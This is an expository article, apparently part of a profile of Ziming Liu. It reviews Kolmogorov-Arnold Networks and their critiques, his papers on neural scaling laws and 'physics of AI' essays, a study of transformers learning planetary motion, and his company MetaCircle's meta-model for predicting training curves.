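A Poisson Flow network is as hard to interpret as any other. Liu, Gan and Tegmark tried to make networks easier to interpret in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), which introduced brain-inspired modular training. The neurons of an ordinary MLP have no location, so those that work together can be anywhere in a layer. In a brain, most connections are short because long ones use more resources. The new method gives each artificial neuron a position and adds a penalty to the loss for every connection, with a larger penalty for longer ones. Training then removes connections the network doesn't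 need and keeps the rest short. Neurons that work together end up side by side, so a person can see the modules in a drawing of the network but still has to work out what each one computes.

### A theorem turned into a network

Liu and his colleagues struggled to interpret MLPs even on simple data that they had made up themselves. "We wanted to change the architecture," he said in MIT Technology Review's *A new way to build neural networks could make AI more understandable*. In January 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* (2024) tells it, he turned in desperation to a result by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They had proved that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written as

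f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where p runs from 1 to n, q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. A function of two variables, for example, needs ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Everything else is addition.

Functions of one variable suit machine learning because they are easy to plot and to fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ones it uses are smooth. They can be jagged or even fractal, and a network cannot learn such curves through training. In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called the theorem irrelevant to learning networks for this reason. Tegmark knew their paper and expected another dead end. Liu spent about a week building prototypes with two layers, as in the formula, and none did well on the scientific tasks he had in mind. Tegmark then suggested adding more layers, which worked.

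Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, defined a layer as a table of one-variable functions, one for each pair of an input and an output. Layers of this kind can have any width and can be stacked to any depth. If x_i are the values in one layer, the j-th value in the next is

Σ_i φ_{j,i}(x_i).

An MLP has a weight on each connection and a fixed function in each node, whereas a KAN has a learned function on each connection and nodes that only add their inputs.

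No known version of the theorem covers these deeper networks. Liu and his coauthors assumed that most functions in science are smooth and built from a few simple parts, and extra layers can help represent such functions. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) can be represented smoothly with three layers but may not be with two.

To make a function learnable, they used a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. They divide the range of the input into G intervals and add up overlapping bumps B_i(x), each of which is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals:

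spline(x) = Σ_i c_i B_i(x).

Training adjusts the heights c_i. If the curve is too coarse, the user can fit a finer spline to it and continue training from there. The team proved that a KAN with cubic pieces can reach an error that shrinks as G⁻⁴, regardless of the number of inputs, if the target has a smooth form of the right shape. In a simple test the error fell more slowly, roughly as G⁻³.

Liu gives an example in his essay *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. Hooke's law, F = kx, multiplies the stiffness k of a spring by its extension x. If both are positive,

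kx = exp(log k + log x).

A KAN can compute the product kx of two positive numbers with three functions. The connections from k and x each apply a logarithm, the node adds the results, and the last connection applies an exponential. With k = 2 and x = 3, the logarithms are 0.693 and 1.099, which add up to 1.792, and the exponential of 1.792 is 6. For numbers of either sign, the network can use kx = ((k + x)² − k² − x²)/2, which takes two nodes in the middle layer. An MLP with the common ReLU function, which consists of two straight lines, can only approximate the product with many flat pieces. In training, one KAN learned to multiply using squares, and another learned to divide positive numbers using logarithms and an exponential.

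### From curves to a formula

Liu and his coauthors demonstrated the whole procedure on data from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²), pretending not to know the formula. They began with five nodes in the middle layer, more than necessary. They added two penalties to the loss, one for the average size of each function and another that favours a few large functions over many small ones. Four of the five nodes became useless during training, and the program pruned them. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

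The user then tells the program to replace each curve with the function it resembles, or asks it for suggestions. The program fits the function's shift and scale, and further training of those few numbers reduces the error to the limit of the computer's precision. The output is 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). Programs such as AI Feynman can also find this formula, but when they fail they often give the user nothing to examine. A KAN still shows its curves, though a person has to recognise them.

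KANs sometimes represented a formula in fewer layers than a construction worked out by hand. One example is Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. The team's construction took five layers, but a pruned KAN needed two. The team realised afterwards that two layers could be enough with a trick physicists know as rapidity, which turns the rule into addition.

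### The first experiments

Before testing KANs on research problems, Liu and Tegmark looked for mathematicians and for specialists in those problems. Yixuan Wang and Thomas Hou joined from the California Institute of Technology, and Vaidya, Soljačić, Ruehle and Halverson also joined, making a team of eight. Five of the eight list IAIFI as an affiliation.

Liu and his colleagues first compared how well KANs and MLPs fit known functions. KANs had lower errors on all 15 special functions they tried, such as Bessel functions. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the two designs had similar errors. On the Poisson equation, which relates a field to its sources, a KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000. They warn that this comparison may be unfair to MLPs, because the true solution is a product of two sines,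 which suits KANs.

The knot experiment repeated 2021 work by a team at the AI company DeepMind. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms it. The task was to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. DeepMind's MLP had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78.0 per cent of the time. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 per cent. Soon after the preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech got 80 per cent from an MLP with only 60 parameters, a result that Liu and his coauthors added to their own paper. The KAN was so much smaller than DeepMind's MLP mostly because that MLP was far larger than the task required.

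The KAN's formulas were less impressive than its accuracy. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had found a short formula that predicts the signature with 83.1 per cent accuracy. The KAN's best automatic formula reached 84.0 per cent but ran over several lines, and its simplest reached 62.6 per cent. The team got something close to the mathematicians' formula only by assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. Liu told Quanta that showing how the signature depends on the other invariants is something "MLPs can't do at all", which is too strong, since the mathematicians had used clues from an MLP. When the team used KANs to search for any relation among the 18 invariants, they found three, all known. "We have not discovered anything new yet," they wrote. SID, which doesn't use a neural network, had already yielded two unknown conserved quantities a year earlier.

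The other research problem was Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps electrons. The task was to find the boundary between trapped and mobile states in models where physicists already knew it. For one model, the boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. The KAN produced a formula with seven terms, and the three largest were the right ones. The user had to help more with a harder model, and got the best short formula by guessing that one of the curves was a hyperbolic cosine.

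KANs took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. This was largely because each connection in a KAN has its own function, and computers are fastest when they apply the same function to a lot of data. Liu regarded this as an engineering problem he had not tried hard to solve. "The physicist in my body would suppress my coder personality," he wrote in a post quoted in Scientific American's *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks*.

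### Reception and a narrower claim

Liu and colleagues posted the preprint on 30 April 2024, and it received 75 citations in about three months. Scientific American quoted a software developer who thought KANs were going to "change EVERYTHING". The ICLR conference accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

By then Liu and colleagues had narrowed their claim. In the original abstract, they wrote that the change "makes KANs outperform MLPs in terms of accuracy and interpretability" and that "much smaller" KANs could match "much larger" MLPs. In the abstract listed for ICLR, they added "on small-scale AI + Science tasks", dropped both uses of "much", and said that training was slow and needed more research. The newer wording fits the experiments better, since neither version included tests on images, sound or language.

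Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Scientific American that researchers should also test KANs where MLPs do well. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), at the National University of Singapore, ran such tests in *KAN or MLP*. They pointed out that comparing networks by parameter count favors KANs. By their formulas, a KAN connection with the spline settings of the knot experiment needs 9 parameters and about 200 arithmetic operations, while an MLP connection needs 1 parameter and 2 operations. They therefore compared the designs both at equal numbers of parameters and at equal computation.

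KANs outperformed MLPs on 7 of 8 formula-fitting tasks from Liu's paper when both had the same number of parameters. The two were roughly level when given equal computation, with KANs ahead on two tasks and behind on one. MLPs did better on all 8 image datasets, both audio datasets and 6 of 8 general machine-learning datasets. They also did better on one of the two text tasks, and the other was close.

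Yu and colleagues then replaced the usual fixed activation functions in MLPs with splines, and these MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula task. This is the most damaging result for KAN's design because it suggests that the accuracy comes from the splines and that moving the functions from the nodes to the connections adds little.

Yu and colleagues also challenged a smaller claim, that KANs can learn new data without forgetting the old. Liu's team had trained a KAN on five peaks of a curve, one after another, and it learned each new peak without forgetting the earlier ones, which an MLP could not do. Yu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in three groups, one after another. After the last group, the KANs got none of the digits from the first two groups right, while an MLP of similar size still got 74 and 65 per cent right. Liu and his coauthors had warned that their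 example was extremely simple and that the result might not carry over.

### Later tests and Liu's answer

Independent tests in 2026 still gave conflicting results. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 structured datasets, nearly the reverse of the Singapore result on similar data. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, which was much smaller and trained much faster. KANs are usually criticized for being slow, but the best MLP in this test was slower because it had 11 hidden layers.

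*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) offers the best explanation for the disagreement. The networks were used to find the energy of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. The KAN beat an MLP with default settings by 9 × 10⁻⁴ in energy. Against an MLP with a better activation function (the fixed function in its nodes) and a well-chosen learning rate, the difference shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and which design was ahead depended on whether training was measured in passes through the data or in seconds. A published gap between KANs and MLPs can thus come from the settings as well as from the design. KANs made better use of their parameters in small networks, with about 400 to 10,000 parameters, and the study recommends them as the safer default for this problem.

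Some researchers doubt that KANs and MLPs are really different designs. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews proofs that the two are formally equivalent under mild assumptions. For example, a KAN built from straight-line pieces computes the same functions as an MLP with ReLU. In his essay, Liu compares this kind of argument to saying that a human and a cup are the same because both consist of atoms. Two networks that can represent the same functions may still differ in how easily they train, how well they generalise and how easily people can read them. The tests support him, since results varied even when both designs could represent the answer.

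Liu's answer to the poor results on images and sound is that no model suits every task. He argues that a model does well when its built-in assumptions match the problem's, so a network that is good at science must be bad at something else. He connects this with two ways of thinking. An MLP has simple parts with complicated connections, and its abilities emerge from the whole, while a KAN has complicated parts joined simply, which is closer to how scientists write their theories. He published the essay soon after the preprint, and later told Quanta that the Singapore results did not surprise him because his team had always aimed at science.

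This answer is reasonable for images and sound, but it doesn't explain why MLPs with splines caught up with KANs on scientific formulas, where KANs should have the advantage. The remaining possible advantage of KANs is readability. Yu and colleagues measured errors, not whether anyone could extract a formula from the network. Brice Ménard, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta that KANs are good at finding a simple equation if there is one, but will probably work best where equations have few variables.

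### KAN 2.0

Liu and his collaborators focused more on science in *KAN 2.0* (2024), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025. Liu described it to Quanta as "more like a user manual than a conventional paper". The paper adds nodes that multiply their inputs, so a network no longer has to build a product from squares or logarithms, and a reader can see at once where two quantities are multiplied. Scientists can also build what they already know into a KAN before training, and afterwards extract what it has learned.

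The tests again used known physics. KANs recovered conserved quantities, symmetries, Lagrangians (the functions from which physicists derive equations of motion) and constitutive laws, which describe how a material responds to a force. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews others' attempts to use KANs on less tidy problems, including forecasting satellite traffic, predicting how sand deforms under load and estimating the properties of battery-type electrolytes. Few such problems are likely to yield a formula as short as Hooke's law, but a partial answer can still be useful. IAIFI points out in its summary of *KAN 2.0* that in chemistry or biology, finding that two variables simply add can already be a discovery.

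## Appointments, research and published views since the doctorate

Liu's work on KAN led to a faculty job as well as citations. Tsinghua's College of AI offered him the post in the fourth year of his doctorate, according to an interview by the business outlet 36Kr in 网易's *拿下两轮数亿元融资，清华博导刘子鸣要造能自己设计模型的「元模型」* (2026). He first worked with the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience and AI. 新浪网's *用AI迭代AI* (2026), a reprinted venture-capital newsletter, dates his return to China to March 2026 and his start at Tsinghua to the end of April. His group there wants to "blaze a trail different from the current scaling laws", according to Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group*.

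In May 2026 Liu also founded a company, MetaCircle (元环智能), and became its chief scientist. Its first funding came from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Liu is a principal investigator and which the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao heads. By October the company had raised several hundred million yuan in two further rounds. Shunwei Capital, the venture firm of Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun, led the first of these, and Baidu's venture arm joined the second. MetaCircle will spend the money on algorithms, staff and benchmarks, according to 雷峰网's *独家丨元环智能获数亿元融资*.

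### Two explanations of scaling laws

*The Quantization Model*, which Liu co-wrote in 2023, attributed neural scaling laws to the data, in which some skills are useful far more often than others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposed a different cause, the limited room inside the network. Ziming Liu was the second author of that paper, between Yizhou Liu, a doctoral student at MIT, and Yizhou's supervisor, Jeff Gore.

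A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. It must represent more than 50,000 tokens using vectors with at most a few thousand entries each. In three dimensions, only three arrows can be at right angles to one another, so a network that has to fit six features into three dimensions must either drop three or let the arrows overlap. This overlapping arrangement is called superposition.

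The team studied it in a toy model. Each input x is a list of n features, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, far fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Each row of the matrix W is the vector for one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants, and the loss is the squared difference between x and y. Feature i appears with probability p_i, and the features are numbered from most common to rarest. The team controlled how much superposition the network had by changing the weight decay.

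With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features well and ignores the others, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored ones. If the frequencies fall as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as m^−(α−1). The Quantization Model has the same relation, with skills instead of features. If the frequencies follow some other curve, the loss does not follow a power law.

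With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the error comes from the overlaps. When feature j is active, the output for feature i picks up a false signal of about W_i · W_j, which adds the square of that number to the loss. Three arrows in a plane do best at 120 degrees to one another, where each squared overlap is 1/4. For ν arrows of length one in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

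(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

or about 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 arrows, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the error, almost regardless of how common each feature is. In toy networks with 10,240 features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three frequency curves that the team tried. When the frequencies fell very steeply, the loss fell faster than that.

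The team then examined four families of open language models. All had strong superposition, and their losses also fell roughly as 1/m. This is better evidence than the Quantization Model had from real language, because the exponent was derived from geometry, not fitted to the same models. But the toy model has no transformer layers, and those layers must cause some of the error in a real model. Other mechanisms could also produce an exponent near 1. NeurIPS accepted the paper for an oral presentation and named it a Best Paper Runner-up, as Yizhou Liu announced on his homepage in November 2025.

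The two Lius and Gore next worked with Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard on training time. Their ICML paper, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), starts from the softmax, the last step of a language model. The softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the score. Often one next word is almost certain, and the network must make its scores very large to give that word nearly all the probability. As the scores grow, the training signal that enlarges them weakens.

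If β is the typical size of the scores, then over a long middle stretch of training the loss is proportional to 1/β and the push to 1/β². So β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², which means that β³ is proportional to the time t, and

L ∝ 1/β ∝ t^(−1/3).

Halving the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value therefore takes eight times as much training. The team checked this on a one-layer network that learned to copy the probabilities of another. When those probabilities were sharply peaked, the loss followed the one-third law, and β grew with an exponent of 0.38, compared with the predicted 0.33. The loss fell much faster when the probabilities were nearly even. The Pythia language models also followed the law.

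Liu and colleagues say that "universal" applies only to that middle stretch. The derivation is also less general than the law, because in some runs with weight decay the loss followed the one-third law although β hardly grew. Liu and colleagues think the weights were changing direction instead. Still, both papers attribute slow improvement partly to the design of the network, which people can change.

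### Physics of AI

Liu calls this kind of research "physics of AI" and argued for it in a series of essays on his website between December 2025 and February 2026. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, he compares AI with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets were, Johannes Kepler found that their orbits are ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force. Liu thinks AI is mostly still at Tycho's stage, and that even its observations are primitive because most people track only a few performance scores. Scaling laws let the field improve its models without understanding them. He calls this a "cognitive debt" that the field will have to repay.

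Liu blames the way researchers publish. He says a paper needs either a large gain in performance or a good story, and a good story has to be surprising or hold in many settings. He says he spends far too much time packaging results into stories and throws away interesting observations that don't fit one. He would like researchers to publish small observations that anyone can reproduce, ideally with a single code notebook and an ordinary processor, so that others can connect and explain them. He has begun doing this on his blog and plans to use the posts in a course at Tsinghua.

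Liu argues in *What's the difference* (January 2026) that physics of AI should be easier than physics. Physicists waited centuries for microscopes and telescopes, and still don't know whether their smallest particles are really the smallest. AI researchers built the whole system they study and can record every weight at every step of training. He concludes that an explanation of a network's large-scale behaviour in terms of its parts must exist, though it may be too complicated to be useful. He says he has "no clue" yet how to find simple explanations in general.

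That last difficulty is bigger than the essay suggests. Researchers could inspect every weight of the small networks in the clock-and-pizza paper, but two years later they still disagreed about whether the networks used one algorithm or two.

In the same essay, Liu distinguishes physics of AI from interpretability. He writes that some people see interpretability as storytelling, "pleasant but useless", while others see it as mathematics, "rigorous but useless". He also complains that the field has no agreed standard for when an explanation is complete. Physics of AI is meant to start by faithfully recording what happens, at several levels of detail, and to explain it later. The two differ more in emphasis than in subject, and Liu would be happy to use the word "interpretability" if people widened its definition.

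### What small models can show

Most of Liu's evidence comes from toy models. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), he defines the term broadly, as anything simpler than a complex network trained on complex data. Researchers can simplify the network and the data separately, whereas a physicist can simplify only the theory and has to take nature's data as they are.

In *What's the difference*, Liu responds to the usual objection that an effect in a small network may disappear in a large one or appear there for a different reason. He writes that an effect can also grow with size or turn into a different effect, and that he is betting on those outcomes. The same cause may also produce different effects in small and large networks. Liu writes that he would "more firmly side with the scaling camp" if every effect turned out to shrink.

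It would be hard to establish that every effect shrinks, especially when a new effect in a large model may count as an old one in another form. Liu's own results are mixed. Grokking mostly shrank outside arithmetic, since he and his co-authors had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it in models trained on film reviews and molecules, but the 1/m law carried over to real language models.

In his February essay, Liu gives a more practical answer, which he calls interpolation. He recommends that researchers move from the toy model to the real one by making one change at a time. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and finding that step helps to explain the difference. He gives the example of a student who noticed something odd in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A small MLP trained on points in a plane behaved the same way, but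 nobody could tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping a full image-generating network and cutting the data to ten pictures, one from each category.

This is a good answer because the procedure could prove him wrong. Its last steps require models that universities can't afford to train, which Liu accepts, and he asks companies to release their models or at least describe what they see in them. He is less convincing when he argues that once researchers understand each component, the step from simple to complex networks is "almost trivial" because they only have to combine the components and correct for their interactions. The critics are worried about exactly those interactions, and only a month earlier he had no clue how to connect one level to the next.

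### Structure and scale

In *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, Liu writes that he has never doubted that scale alone could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) if energy and data were unlimited. He objects that both are limited and that scaling wastes them. Neural networks do badly on unfamiliar cases, so companies collect more data and train larger models until little is unfamiliar.

His alternative is structure, because structure allows compression. Describing a snowflake point by point takes endless data, but a rule for its repeating pattern is short. Likewise, an ellipse can replace a table of a planet's positions, and one law of force can explain many orbits. Liu sorts tasks by how far they can be compressed. Physics-like tasks reduce to short formulas, chemistry-like tasks have a clear structure but only approximate rules, and biology-like tasks have mainly statistical regularities.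 Symbolic programs are good at the first kind and ordinary networks at the last. Liu wants to start from the middle kind, and he gives KAN as an example of a network that does so.

In the essay, Liu rates structured AI "good" at all three kinds of task, but the evidence for KANs does not support that rating. In the Singapore tests, KANs performed worse than MLPs on every image and audio dataset. The efficiency argument is stronger, and Liu had a chance to test it in work on planets.

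Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of planetary motion. Its predictions were very accurate, but they found no sign that it had learned the force of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), by Liu, Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and Tolias, investigated why. All four listed Stanford as their affiliation.

One cause was the way the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary symbol, so nothing told the network that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. That is too blurred for working out distances, and gravity depends on distance. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the error of the network's map depended on the number of bins V and the amount of data D:

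1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using the raw coordinates avoids this problem, but small errors then build up because the network feeds each prediction back in to make the next. Liu and colleagues added noise to the inputs during training to make the network tolerate such errors, and raw coordinates then did better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

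The other cause was memory. With a long record of past positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a very short one, it developed an internal representation of the force. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, because over a short time Δt the next one is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity produces at the present position.

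The experiment supports Liu's case, since a few design changes achieved what training on 20 billion tokens had not. But the team shortened the model's memory because they knew that Newton's law is local in time. Someone studying an unknown system would lack that knowledge and might accept the ellipses, which also give good predictions. The team calls the problem a test for AI scientists and argues that people are unlikely to trust general-purpose networks with unknown laws if the networks cannot recover known ones. Their concern is whether AI is a reliable scientific tool, which is a narrower question than AI safety.

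Liu also calls abstraction, the ability to compare and reuse structures, a central bottleneck on the way to AGI. His example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. Scores have since risen sharply. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 per cent in one adapted for OpenAI's models. It also scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

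The kind of abstraction these puzzles test is evidently no longer much of a bottleneck. But the scores aren't enough to decide between structure and scale, because Liu already counts step-by-step reasoning and agent frameworks as structure that people add from outside the network. He had bet that the next wave of progress would come from structure inside the network, and it is impossible to tell from a test score where the progress came from. His definition does make the claim hard to refute, since he could credit almost any success of a reasoning model to structure. A fairer test of his argument would be to compare how much data and energy different designs need to reach the same score.

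### A model that designs models

MetaCircle grew out of an experiment Liu did on himself in early 2026. For nearly two months, he picked a random dataset each day and predicted the training curve, the graph of a model's performance during training, before running the model. At first he could not predict the details at all, but around the fiftieth day he felt that he suddenly understood how to do it. He told 36Kr in the 网易 interview that if a brain could learn this, a machine could too.

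He calls that machine a meta-model. It takes a network's design as input and predicts its training curve, so researchers can discard poor designs without training them. Most companies that use AI to improve AI rely on language models that write code and run many experiments. Liu thinks language suits text, mathematics and programming, which he puts at 30 per cent of the world's problems, but cannot express this sort of intuition. He cites results from Architecture IQ, MetaCircle's own test of predicting which of several networks will perform best after training. On questions about architecture alone, GPT-6 Astra scored under 40 and people about 60, and letting language models think for longer did not help.

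In November MetaCircle described three networks it had redesigned with the meta-model, according to ITBear科技资讯's *元环智能用元模型重设架构，训练速度提升近七倍* (2026). One controls a simulated humanoid robot that copies reference movements. The original network summarised the upcoming movement before combining it with the robot's own state, although what matters in the movement depends on whether the robot is about to fall. The new network compares the movement with the robot's state before summarising it. It has about a fifth as many parameters, and after 26.6 minutes of training it matched the result the original reached in three hours. Part of that speedup came from engineering work on the code.

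The second network predicts collisions from videos of moving objects. The new design subtracts each moment from the next, so the network receives changes over time directly. The network's accuracy rose from 59.0 to 85.7 per cent with the same data and number of parameters. The third network, which predicts the next frames of a video game, improved by 18.4 per cent on one measure of video quality and 7.4 per cent on another.

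These large gains fit Liu's view that a better structure can replace size, but they are weaker evidence for the meta-model itself. To show that its intuition matters, the company would have to compare the meta-model with human designers, or with a language model running experiments, on the same budget.

The plan is also slightly at odds with Liu's essays. He told 36Kr that he has always wanted to write down the Newtonian equations behind AI, and at the World AI Conference in July he said he wanted AI to move from experience to science (邢, 2026, *不走寻常路的年轻人，凭什么定义下一代AI？*). A machine that predicts training curves could be very useful without explaining any of them, just as the transformer with a long memory predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity. According to 新浪网, MetaCircle's answer is that later systems should learn the mechanisms behind their experiments as well as the results.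 For now it is concentrating on data recorded over time, such as weather and electricity demand, and it plans to release a general meta-model in 2027.
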